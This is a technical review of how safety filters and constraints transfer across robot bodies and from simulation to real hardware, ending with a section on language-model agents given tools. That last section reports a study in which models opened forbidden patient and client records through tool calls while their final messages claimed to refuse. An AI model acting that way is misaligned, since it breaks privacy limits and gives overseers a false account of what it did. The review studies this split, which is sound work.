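The critic's score approximates the reachability value V, which is negative inside the robot's backward reachable tube. It satisfies

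V(s) = min{ h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

where h(s) is the present distance between the obstacle and the robot or anything it is holding, and f(s, a) is the next state.

Nobody can compute V on a grid for two arms with a dozen joints, so the critic learns it by trial and error in simulation. Its target for the score of a state and action is

y = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max_a′ Q(s′, a′) }

where Q is the critic's own estimate, s′ is the next state and γ is 0.9. This discount makes training manageable but shortens the critic's foresight. At 25 control steps a second, a collision one second away has a weight of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore flag a set of states no larger than the true tube, and usually smaller, which is an error on the side of missed violations.

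### Holding out each robot in turn

Tabbara and colleagues tested CrossSafe in a simulator on five two-armed robots. The robots had to put bread in a basket, put a container on a plate, put a burger and fries in place, and stack blocks and bowls. The researchers put a drink carton in the robot's way and used a planner that ignored it. They trained five filters on four robots each and tested every filter on all five robots, with 50 runs per robot on each task. For comparison, they also trained five filters on one robot each.

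The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot, or something it was holding, touched the carton.

| Robot | No filter | Filters whose four training robots included this one | Filter trained on the other four | Filters trained on one other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 | 45.8 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
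| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 | 63.9 |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 | 34.8 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 | 54.4 |

On average, then, a filter still prevented some collisions on a robot it had never controlled. The strongest evidence for sharing a filter comes from the Franka-Panda. This robot has seven joints in each arm and the others have six, so the filter had to control a joint that none of its training robots had. Collisions fell by 5.6 percentage points, and the robot completed slightly more tasks than it did without a filter.

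On the Piper, by contrast, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0% with a filter that had not trained on that robot, and they fell on only one of the five tasks. The rise was 11 collisions in 250 runs, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the filter helped. Filters trained on a single other robot did better on average on both the Piper and the Aloha.

The overall advantage of training on four robots was 4.6 percentage points, but the individual filters' averages had a standard deviation of about 8 points. The four-robot filters also started with 400 recorded runs instead of 100, so some of their advantage may come from having more data rather than from the variety of bodies.

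A bigger reservation is that HoloBrain-0, the pretrained network beneath the filter, may have been trained on the held-out robot. Tabbara and colleagues excluded that robot from the filter's training, but they acknowledge this possibility. They used a version of HoloBrain-0 made for the same simulator, which makes it more likely. The result shows that a filter can extend to a robot it was not trained on, but not how CrossSafe would handle a robot new to both the filter and HoloBrain-0.

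The filter also over-restricts the robots considerably, which the collision figures don't show. When it had trained on the Aloha, it cut that robot's collisions to 13.3%, but task completion fell from 24.0% to 2.2%. Averaged over all the robots, success fell from 32.2% to 23.7% on training robots and to 29.4% on held-out ones.

Tabbara and colleagues also built a version that largely ignores the body. It uses a different pretrained network, X-VLA, and describes each arm only by the state of its hand. On held-out robots it had collisions in 53.8% of runs and completed 16.7% of tasks, worse than CrossSafe on both counts. On the Piper it had collisions in only 23.2% of runs, but it completed just 5.6% of tasks. Because the pretrained network and the description of the body both changed, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of either.

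Removing parts of CrossSafe gives a cleaner comparison. Without the 16 extra numbers, the collision rate on held-out robots averaged 49.7%, practically the same as with them. HoloBrain-0 still supplied the position of every link, which may have been enough for most arms. The additions mattered more for the seven-jointed Franka-Panda, where removing the extra numbers, the distance-based attention or both raised the collision rate to between 66.4% and 79.2%, higher than with no filter.

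CrossSafe has no formal guarantee and has not yet run on a physical robot. It would have to run faster to do so, because a full calculation takes 73 ms on the graphics processor used, while the robot needs a new command every 40 ms. All five robots in the test are pairs of arms doing the same tabletop work, so the test varied shape and reach more than the kind of dynamics that make a truck brake differently from a car.

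### A separate shield for each robot

The Guangdong Bifang engineers let a learned model choose among actions but give it no say over which actions are allowed. Their system works like this:

1. A general robot policy, a conventional planner and a library of skills propose up to 16 short sequences of actions.
2. A shared network predicts the result of each sequence over the next two seconds, with a description of the robot as one of its inputs.
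3. Further networks estimate how much progress each sequence would make and how likely it is to cause a collision, get the robot stuck or fail. The system combines these estimates into a ranking.
4. A shield, which contains no learned parameters, removes every sequence that fails any of eight checks.
5. The robot begins the best sequence left. If none is left, it stops, backs up to an earlier state, looks for a new plan or calls a human, in that order.

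The shield takes its parameters from a specification of the particular robot. It checks for collisions using the robot's true footprint plus a margin for sensor noise, and it checks joint positions, speed and acceleration, stability, slopes and steps, contact between the robot's own parts, and forbidden areas. It also checks stopping distance, requiring that after the part of the sequence it is about to carry out, the robot must still be able to perform a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. Like a tube, this check keeps the robot out of states in which a crash is unavoidable, but it uses a braking model that someone has written down.

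To add a robot, engineers supply a new specification and verify its braking manoeuvre. They do not retrain the network.

Any sequence the robot selects is guaranteed to have passed all eight checks, however badly the learned parts perform. A penalty for predicted collisions would not guarantee this, because a network that was wrong enough could still rank a dangerous action first. This matters because the engineers' own collision predictor, with its threshold set to catch 90% of collisions in one dataset, caught only 86% in another.

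They tested the system in a simulator, with 600 runs for each configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With a simple one-step collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| With the full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With the learned ranking and no shield | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The full shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the ranking mainly helped the robot finish its tasks, and seems to make up for the shield's tendency to leave the robot stuck. The full system completed significantly more tasks than the shield alone, but its three-point lead over the ranking alone could be chance. The difference between the full system and the ranking alone is much clearer in collisions, which occurred in roughly 18 runs compared with 54.

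Some collisions still happened with the shield in place. That is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the checks. The checks prevent a collision only if the specification is accurate or errs on the side of caution about the real robot, and the map of free space is right. The engineers say the guarantee doesn't cover transparent obstacles, unexpected loads or people who step in after the check.

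If the body model is wrong, the shield can approve actions that lead to a crash. Suppose the specification lists a truck's braking deceleration as 4 m/s², but a heavy load has reduced it to 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shield would let the truck get as close as 50 m to a wall before braking. The truck now needs almost 67 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at 10 m/s.

Checking the shield takes 14 ms, fast enough to run at every control step. Ranking the candidates typically takes 590 ms on the robot's own computer, so the robot does not wait for it. If the ranking is late, the robot falls back on the policy and the shield.

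The experiment did not compare robots, so its results neither support nor undermine the engineers' claim that safety modules should stay separate. The engineers base that claim on engineering principle. They planned a test with data from many robots but have not run it, and they have not used a real robot.

### Recomputing safe actions from the robot's own kinematics

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) reports results on more than one arm for a method originally called Any-Body Guard. Every arm uses the same algorithm, which recalculates which movements are safe for that arm in its current position, so it needs no safety training.

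The calculation takes place in configuration space, which has one axis for each joint. A single point in this space gives the posture of the whole arm, including its elbow. The guard needs a function that reports whether a given posture would cause a collision. Beaudin and colleagues get this from a simulated copy of the scene, using the standard file that describes a robot's links and joints. The guard then proceeds as follows:

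1. Take the box of all postures that the arm could reach in the next control step.
2. Sample 1,024 postures from it at random, add some near the proposed movement, and check each one for collisions.
3. If few enough of them collide to pass a statistical test, accept the region. Otherwise, slice off the colliding parts with flat cuts and sample again, up to 12 times.
4. If the region is smaller than the box in the direction of the proposed movement, shorten the movement in proportion. If no region passed the test, move the arm towards the centre of the last one.

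Shortening the movement in proportion slows the arm as it approaches an obstacle, even when the original movement would have been safe. When the test fails, the arm moves towards the centre. When the researchers made it stop instead, it got stuck near obstacles and its success rate fell from 66% to 44%.

With the chosen settings, the guarantee should leave at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of an accepted region leads to a collision. This limits the risk of a particular movement only if movements fall evenly across the region. Beaudin and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable, but a policy that keeps pushing towards an obstacle might not satisfy it. The sample size also looks too small. Their formula requires about 2,100 samples to keep the chance at 0.5%, and with the 1,024 they list, it rises to about 8%.

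The guard did well in a simulation where a Franka Panda arm had to take a can from a cluttered bin and drop it in another.

| Method | Tasks completed | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| RAIL, an earlier method with a simplified arm model | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| Any-Body Guard | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The last column is a percentage of time steps, not runs. At an average of 1,057 steps a run, 0.04% is about 85 steps over the 200 runs. Those steps could all come from one long contact in a single run or be spread over as many as 85 runs, so the figure can't be compared with CrossSafe's.

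The researchers also tested the guard on a real arm, an xArm7, with an obstacle in its path and a policy that had never encountered one. The unguarded arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs and completed 52% of its tasks. With the guard, it hit nothing in 25 runs and completed 44%. Its successful runs averaged 97 seconds instead of 54, and the guard altered 71% of the movements in them. In another 20 runs, the researchers estimated the obstacle's position with a camera and treated the obstacle as 2 mm larger to allow for error. The arm again hit nothing.

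With only 25 runs, a result of no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 11%. Still, the same statistical settings worked on both arms, although the researchers adjusted the maximum movement size. On the real arm, they also added a safety margin, so that the guard moved the arm towards the centre of the region whenever the policy's movement would have ended very close to the edge. There is thus direct evidence from hardware that Any-Body Guard is portable, but no such evidence for CrossSafe or the Guangdong Bifang system.

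The guard's safe region is defined by posture, not speed. In effect, the guard recomputes the failure set for each arm, on the assumption that the arm will end up where its controller sends it. That assumption is reasonable for small, slow movements, but a heavy arm moving fast might overshoot and would need a stopping check like the one in the Guangdong Bifang shield.

The guard also depends on an accurate model of the arm and a list of nearby objects with their sizes and positions. Beaudin and colleagues restrict their claims to objects that stay still or move only occasionally. Handling people who move about would require further work, as would enforcing a norm such as "do not spill the liquid", for which nobody has a quick test.

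### Learned or calculated, shared or separate

The dispute combines two independent choices: whether robots share a safety model, and whether that model is learned or calculated. In *VAMOS* (2025), a shared planner proposes paths in the camera image, and each robot has its own small model, trained in simulation, that predicts whether the robot could follow them. A four-legged robot can accept a path up a staircase that a wheeled one must reject. Rejecting infeasible paths tripled the success rate on a single robot. A separate module can therefore be learned instead of written by hand, but a learned module lacks the Guangdong Bifang shield's independence from training errors.

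In *Cross-Embodiment Motion Planning by Coupling Body-Agnostic World Model with Differentiable Ego-Dynamics*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use one navigation policy for different robots but measure each robot's body directly. One network predicts how the view will change as the camera moves, whichever robot is carrying it. A short set of equations uses the robot's speed limits, acceleration limits, response times and footprint to predict how the camera will move after a command. The policy trains on the two together and receives the same measurements as inputs. Training penalizes the policy for leaving too little clearance within the robot's stopping distance.

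On seven simulated robots, from wheeled bases to humanoids, this policy matched policies trained separately for each robot. It also steered a real wheeled robot it had never trained on, after three minutes of driving to measure how that robot responds. The policy is not guaranteed to avoid collisions, but the result weakens the objection that body models are too laborious to produce, since a few minutes of measurement may be enough for a robot on flat ground. It also makes the interpolation argument less decisive, because a shared network does not have to infer a robot's braking from its appearance if engineers measure and supply it.

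*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) goes furthest towards sharing. It proposes building safety signals into the representation that the robot acts from, instead of using a separate filter, so that the robot stops or calls a human when a situation is unfamiliar. This could catch hazards that nobody listed. But the signal would depend on the same learned representation as the policy, so one error could affect both.

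For avoiding collisions, a separate calculation for each robot currently seems better than a shared filter. Engineers can usually obtain a robot's dimensions, and a computer can quickly use them to check a posture. CrossSafe needs the same dimensions, since it uses each robot's link file to compute positions and velocities. Once trained, it doesn't need a list of objects because it works from camera images. A shared filter is more useful where there is no good scene model or where the hazard is hard to express as a formula, although CrossSafe still needed a formula for clearance during training.

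Engineers could also combine the two by having a shared learned filter choose among actions that a robot-specific shield has already allowed. Errors in the learned filter would then slow the robot or make it fail its task, but they could cause an accident only if the shield had also allowed an unsafe action.

### What would settle the disagreement

The published results don't show which design is better, because the studies use different simulators, tasks and obstacles, and count collisions differently. A fair comparison would run a shared filter and a robot-specific one on the same physical robots, with the same policy and obstacles. Neither the shared filter nor its pretrained network should have been trained on data from those robots. The researchers would need to report tasks completed as well as the share of runs with a collision, since CrossSafe's Aloha result shows that the collision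 figure can be misleading on its own.

The robots should differ in braking as well as shape. If the Guangdong Bifang engineers are right, the shared filter will do worst on robots whose stopping distances do not follow the pattern of its training robots, such as a small robot with weak brakes. That performance gap will shrink with more training robots if Tabbara and colleagues are right, but so far they have compared only filters trained on one robot and on four.

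The comparison should also include errors in the information each design relies on. Researchers could attach a weight that is missing from the robot's specification, or shift an object a few centimetres from its listed position. An exact calculation that uses the wrong position might do worse than a learned filter that observes the object. The added weight would be a harder test for both, because CrossSafe's inputs include the velocity of each link but not its mass.

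## When the constraint is right and the simulator is wrong

Engineers often write a safety constraint by hand, train a policy to obey it in a simulator, and then run that policy on a real robot. The cost function and its limit are the same in both places, so if the real robot exceeds the limit, the cause must be a difference between how it moves and how its simulated version moves, not a mistake in constraint inference.

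If a simulated truck brakes twice as hard as the real one, for instance, a policy trained in the simulator will brake too late, and the real truck will hit the wall. The truck that relied on the car's learned boundary crashed in the same way, but that boundary was a proxy, whereas the constraint here is the wall itself.

### Why an average over simulators can hide the real cost

Engineers expect their simulators to be inaccurate and usually compensate with domain randomization, which varies properties such as mass, friction and motor strength from one simulated copy of the machine to the next. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends measuring what one can and randomizing over the remaining uncertainty. It also recommends choosing a new random value for each property about as often as that property really changes, which is once per run for an object's mass and at every reading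 for sensor noise.

With a safety constraint, the training problem becomes:

choose π to maximise E_ξ[J_ξ(π)], subject to E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d

Here ξ is a set of properties that defines one simulator. J_ξ(π) and C_ξ(π) are the expected discounted reward and cost of policy π in that simulator, E_ξ is the average over simulators, and d is the cost limit.

The constraint limits only the policy's average cost across simulators. A policy with a cost of 5 in four simulators and 25 in a fifth has an average cost of 9, which satisfies a limit of 10. On a real machine that behaves like the fifth simulator, the policy will far exceed that limit.

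The average can also be too low because every simulator errs in the same direction. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, give an example in which a robot makes one choice and then stays for good in one of two states. The first state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second brings neither. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and simulators that are off by 0.05, the figures are:

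| Action | Chance of the costly state in every simulator | Simulated cost | Real chance | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

If the limit is 4.95, training selects the bold action, because it earns more and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, only the cautious action meets the limit. Adding more simulators of this kind would not help, and the same thing can happen no matter how small the error is.

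### The SPiDR bound

As and colleagues prove a limit on how far the real cost of a policy can exceed its simulated cost:

C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E[D(s, a)]

D(s, a) is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one. When outcomes are random, D is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. The last average is over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation.

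The factor γ/(1 − γ) accounts for simulator errors adding up over the whole run, with later ones discounted. It is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Suppose the simulator misplaces a robot by 1 cm per step on average, and each centimetre can change the future cost by up to 0.2 (L = 0.2). The second term is then 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 19.8 at γ = 0.99. To guarantee a real cost of at most 25, the designer would have to bring the simulated cost down to 23.2 at γ = 0.9 and 5.2 at γ = 0.99. In practice the difference between the two cases may be larger, because L depends on a sum of future costs and so tends to grow with γ too.

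The bound is useful only if L is finite, and for some hard constraints it isn't. For example, suppose a truck brakes as hard as it can, with no randomness, and any collision has a cost of 1. The future cost is zero just outside the truck's backward reachable tube, but a crash is certain just inside it, so the cost jumps at the edge and no finite L works. Designers can soften the jump by making the cost depend on the force of the impact. For their race car, As and colleagues set the cost of touching an obstacle to the car's kinetic energy.

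Because D depends on the state, a policy can lower its bound by avoiding states where the simulators are inaccurate. As et al. therefore add a penalty for model error to the cost at each step. If the penalty is at least as large as the true error term, any policy that meets the cost limit in simulation will also meet it on the real machine.

### Disagreement as a substitute for error

Nobody can calculate that penalty in advance, since it requires knowing the real dynamics. SPiDR, which stands for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization, estimates it from how much the simulators disagree:

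1. Run the policy in a batch of randomized simulators.
2. At each step, give the same state and action to n further simulators and record the next state that each predicts.
3. Add up the variances of the predicted positions, speeds and other components of the state. Call the total v(s, a).
4. Replace the cost c with c + λv, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses.
5. Train the policy on the new cost with any constrained solver.

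In a task where a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, v was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where a small difference in motor strength decides which way it falls. For a simulated four-legged robot, v rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

As and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the worst error of any simulator is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

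where the C terms are constants apart from logarithmic factors. The last two terms shrink as the designer adds simulators. The second does not, because ε measures how far reality may lie from the simulators' average, and no amount of simulation can reveal that. SPiDR's penalty includes only the v term, so λ has to be large enough to make up for the rest.

Suppose every simulated truck starts to brake the instant it receives the command, while the real brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond. At 20 m/s, the real truck travels an extra 2 m before it slows down. The simulators may differ in mass and friction, but none includes the delay, so v does not reflect it. The theorem excludes severe cases of this kind by assuming that the average simulator gives some probability to every next state that can really occur. An effect missing from every simulator can break that assumption.

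The proof also needs the predictions to have some minimum spread everywhere. As and colleagues consider this mild because real systems have noise, but the spread must come from the simulators, so real noise helps only if they include it. When the simulators include randomness, v reflects both that randomness and the disagreement between simulators. In the example of the bold and cautious actions, all the simulators are identical, yet v is about 0.25 for both actions because the outcome is random. A suitable λ would still make the robot choose the cautious action, but only because it lowers the limit regardless of the action.

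### Tests on two robots and six simulated tasks

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range. The researchers trained the policies only in simulation, then ran each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times on the real robot.

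SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots. Plain domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots. The results are average accumulated costs, not the share of runs that broke the limit, so they show that the average violation was large but not how often violations occurred. Repeating the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm produced the same pattern.

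As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under uncertain dynamics. On the Go1, RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This comparison is less informative because RAMU trained in a single simulator without randomization. They suggest that combining RAMU with randomization might improve its performance.

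In each of the six simulated tasks, the test changed something that had stayed fixed in training, such as the length of a pole or the friction of the floor, so all the training simulators shared the same error. For the simulated race car the error was structural, because the training model left out the forces between tyre and ground. SPiDR met the cost limit in all six tasks, and on the race car it was the only method that did. Plain domain randomization underestimated the cost and exceeded the limit.

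This is better than the theory guarantees. A tyre force missing from the simulator probably does the most harm in the same states where the robot is sensitive to small changes in mass or motor strength, so a penalty on errors from those changes often covers errors from the missing force too. The two sets of states may not coincide on another machine.

Averaging over a wider range of simulated dynamics did not make the car safe. As and colleagues trained the simulated race car with throttle settings from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in stages until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The car still broke the limit in the test. Every range had the same midpoint, so each widening added slow cars to the average along with fast ones. Varying the throttle setting also cannot reproduce a tyre force that the simulator leaves out.

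Lowering the cost limit in simulation was not enough either. The researchers tried limits as low as zero for the race car, but the real car still broke the original limit, and the solver could not find a policy that met the zero limit even in simulation. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those where the simulator is accurate.

The choice of λ weakens the claim that SPiDR needs no practice on the real robot. As and colleagues start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then reduce it during trials on the robot until the real cost comes close to the limit. They point out that the first deployment is already safe if the starting value is large enough, but judging what is large enough takes some knowledge of the simulator's accuracy, which is in doubt.

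### Dropping the assumption that safety dynamics stay the same

Another approach is to train a cautious policy in the source setting and use it to protect a new policy learning in the target. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) calls the cautious policy the guide. The guide trains on costs alone, before anyone has specified the task. The method assumes that the source preserves the dynamics that matter for safety. For example, a robot has to brake and turn in the laboratory as it will outside.

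*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) drops this assumption and allows the target to have any dynamics from a set U. It still makes three weaker assumptions: that the robot has the same actions in both settings, that target states can be translated into source states without losing anything that affects future costs, and that the dynamics in U differ from one another by a bounded amount.

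Under these conditions, they prove that, for some distance δ, any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source's is also safe under all dynamics in U, provided the source's cost limit is no higher than the target's. The proof sets δ to the distance between the source and the member of U farthest from it, so every target lies within δ of the source.

The theorem justifies training for robustness, but it gives no way to find δ without knowing U. It also does not guarantee that a safe policy exists for such a wide range, as Zubia and colleagues acknowledge.

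Training disturbs the guide's actions instead of randomizing the physics. One version mixes in random noise with weight α, and another mixes in the actions of an adversary that tries to raise the cost. A third rewards the guide for varying its own actions. In the target, the new policy, called the student, acts until the robot incurs its first cost, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the run.

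The researchers first tested the guides alone on a simulated robot that had to avoid 1 to 16 obstacles. They tried 64 combinations of the robot's mass and friction, varying each from half to one and a half times its original value. The table gives the expected cost under the worst combination for guides trained with random noise.

| Task | Cost limit | No noise | α = 0.29 | Lowest at any α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
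| 1 fixed hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 relocating hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| 8 hazards and 8 vases | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.7 |

Noise could greatly reduce the worst cost, but it brought the cost within the limit only in the simplest task. In the hardest task, the setting that had worked well in other tasks made the cost worse. No guide trained against an adversary met the limit in the worst case in any task. Zubia and colleagues caution that they trained only one batch of guides, so the table cannot show which value of α is best.

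They then used a guide from the second task to protect a student controlling a robot with one and a half times the mass and half the friction, which makes stopping much harder. The student was safe almost from the start with the robust guide (α = 0.29), but not with a guide trained by the earlier method.

A robust guide does not always protect the student well, though. In the first task, when the student chose its actions partly at random, the guide with a worst cost of only 3.2 led to early training costs up to 195% higher than learning from scratch. This may be because the guide takes over only after the robot has incurred a cost, when the robot may already be in a state that the guide would never have entered and cannot easily leave.

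### A safe policy with a slow controller

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) studies training in a deliberately inaccurate simulator. A drone moves sideways by tilting, so its tilt affects its position, but its position does not affect how it tilts. Engineers call this one-way dependence a cascade. In the simulator, the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly, which simplifies training. On the full drone, a separate low-level controller uses the rotors' force to produce the tilt and needs time to follow each command.

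If the policy stays in the safe set throughout a run of the simple model with probability at least 1 − δ, then on the full drone it does so with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here δ is a probability, α is the fraction of the tilt error that remains from one step to the next, and β is the fraction of each change in the command that becomes new error. The initial error is e₀, D is a limit on the total change in the command over the run, and L measures how much a tilt error affects the drone's motion. If δ = 0.025, e₀ = 0, LβD = 0.02 and α = 0.8, the drone is safe with a probability of at least 87.5%. With a more sluggish controller, where α = 0.95, this lower bound falls to 57.5%.

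This result covers the chance of ever leaving the safe set, which suits a norm such as "do not hit the wall" better than a limit on average cost does. It also traces the problem to a part that engineers can measure and replace. But D sums every change in command, so the guarantee becomes vacuous on long runs if the policy keeps adjusting the tilt.

Rabiei and colleagues trained one policy to fly a simulated drone to a goal on the edge of the safe region, then ran it with a range of controllers, each from 100 starting points. The drone left the safe region only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also followed the commands worst. The experiment supports the trend but not the formula itself, because a finite L requires some randomness in the drone's motion and the simulated equations have none.

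### What a violation says about the constraint

In the drone experiment, the policy and the constraint stayed the same, and only the controller determined whether the drone was safe. In As and colleagues' experiments, policies that satisfied a correct constraint in simulation violated it on physical robots. A correct constraint is therefore not enough for safe transfer. If the researchers had learned these constraints from demonstrations, they would have seen the same violations and could easily have mistaken them for evidence that the learner had picked up a proxy.

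The transfers from the Ant to other simulated robots largely avoided this ambiguity, because the researchers trained and tested each new agent in the same setting. Engineers who train in a simulator and deploy on hardware do face it. A violation on the real robot does not by itself show that the constraint was a proxy, so before they decide what to repair, they have to determine whether the constraint was wrong or the robot was unable to comply with it.

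A record with no violations can also be misleading, because a large uncertainty penalty may make a car drive so slowly that it never reaches the states where a learned constraint is wrong.

### What caution costs

Any penalty for uncertainty rules out some policies that would have been safe. In their SPiDR paper, As and colleagues note that a robot may avoid rewarding states only because the simulators disagree about them. In their tests the loss was modest. The Go1 lost about as much reward when it moved to hardware with SPiDR as it did with plain domain randomization, and the real race car did better with SPiDR because the faster policies overshot the goal.

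The results in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) are less favourable. The paper compares controllers that push a T-shaped block to a target. Each scores plans by their worst, average or best result across several randomized models. The controller that used the worst result generally performed worst. It often stalled, and its performance fell as the number of models grew. It chose plans that were mediocre in every model over plans that were good in most. This controller was pessimistic about the task, whereas SPiDR is pessimistic only about the safety cost, which may explain why SPiDR loses less performance.

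Plain domain randomization also involves a trade-off. A wider range of simulators covers larger errors but makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative (*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about poorly tuned randomization in *Sampling-based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Sim2Real Learning*, and favour measuring the robot's properties more precisely.

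Training on data from the real machine can recover some of the lost performance. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), starts with a policy trained under the wrong dynamics and keeps learning under the true ones. In benchmark tasks, it satisfied the safety constraints and outperformed the methods it was compared with.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use real data to decide whether to deploy a new policy. They object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and gives no definite assurance about a particular policy on a particular machine. Their method, Dejavu, uses recordings of an older, safe policy running on the real machine to calculate an upper bound on the new policy's real cost. It gives more weight to runs whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose. It approves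 the new policy only if the bound is below the limit.

A poor simulator cannot invalidate Dejavu's bound, because the recordings come from the real machine. It can only produce worse candidates, which need more recordings to pass or never pass. In three simulated tests, Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed safe, but Dejavu earned more reward, and the researchers had to tune SPiDR's penalty separately for each task.

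In two of those tests, however, Dejavu was allowed 10 million steps on the machine that stood in for the real one, while SPiDR used none. Dejavu also assumes that the real machine's dynamics stay fixed and that it is already running a safe policy. An engineer with a new robot body has no such policy at first and must either design one that is safe by construction or try one out on the robot.

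## Language-model agents that move from text to tools

A language model in a chat window can act only by writing. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as one that retrieves a patient's record or transfers money, which the model uses by writing tool calls. The tools expand the set of available actions, but nothing else need change. A hospital clerk can make the same request as before, and the norm "do not open a patient's record without permission" stays the same.

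In chat, a model can meet this norm by declining in words. Developers who train it on chats may therefore teach it a proxy, "answer requests like this one with a refusal", which matches the norm as long as the model can only produce text. Once the model has tools, it can write a refusal and still open the record.

Giving a language model new tools resembles moving a constraint to a robot with an extra joint. Training has shaped how the model chooses among its old actions, but it provides no direct evidence of how the model will use the new ones. Yue and colleagues' guarantees don't apply here because they require the source and target settings to have the same actions.

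The comparison with robots is limited, though. A robot that gets a new body loses the old one, but a model that gets tools can still write text, so it can follow a norm in its text and break it in its tool calls. A model also has an advantage over a robot, because it can read a description of each new tool and has learned from a great deal of text about medical records and who may see them. But safety training does not usually produce a separate cost function that an engineer could give to another agent. Developers instead carry over the whole policy, much as engineers do when they run a simulator-trained policy on hardware. Developers also have no equivalent of recomputing a braking distance, because whether a call is allowed often depends on who is asking and what that person has permission to do, which they can't find out by measuring the model.

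### Refusing in words and calling the tool

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for this split in six models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. Three came from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three from Chinese ones (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). Each model acted as an assistant in six workplaces, including a drug trial, a school and a law firm, with four or five mock tools in each. The tools returned invented data with planted personal details.

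Most requests asked for data that the assistant should not open. Half of the requests named the tool to use, and the other half described only the goal. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every request under three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The safety-reinforced prompt also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The third encouraged it to call tools freely. This produced 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 controls with legitimate requests.

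Fixed rules determined whether any attempted call was forbidden, and a text-matching program determined whether the model's final message contained a refusal. In 219 runs with the safety-reinforced prompt, the model had made a forbidden call, but its final message contained a refusal and revealed no personal details. These were about 5% of the roughly 4,500 runs with that prompt, and they included runs from all six models. The model made one forbidden call in 167 of them and two in the other 52. Almost half of the 219 runs came from the law firm.

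The models differed widely in how often they had made a forbidden call when they refused in text. Under the safety-reinforced prompt, the rate was 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek. Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, it was 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 runs).

These cases are harder to interpret because the program scored only the message after the last tool call, so every refusal it counted came after the forbidden call. A model may have opened a record, seen its contents and then declined to pass them on. That still breaks the norm "do not open the record", but it is a different failure from announcing a refusal and then acting against it.

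In a third of the runs, a separate program blocked forbidden calls and sent the model a denial message. A model that then wrote "I cannot access this record" may only have been reporting the block. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 split cases across all three system prompts, and the breakdown of runs without blocking contains 511. The runs with blocking thus produced about half of the cases, though they were only a third of all runs. The blocking program also removed personal details from the tools' output, which made it easier for a reply to count as safe and may explain some of the excess. The 219 probably include a fair number of both kinds, but the 511 cases without blocking need another explanation.

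The safety-reinforced prompt helped all six models, mainly by reducing how often they used tools. The table gives percentages of runs, excluding legitimate requests.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | No call of any kind, neutral prompt | No call of any kind, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 22 | 67 |
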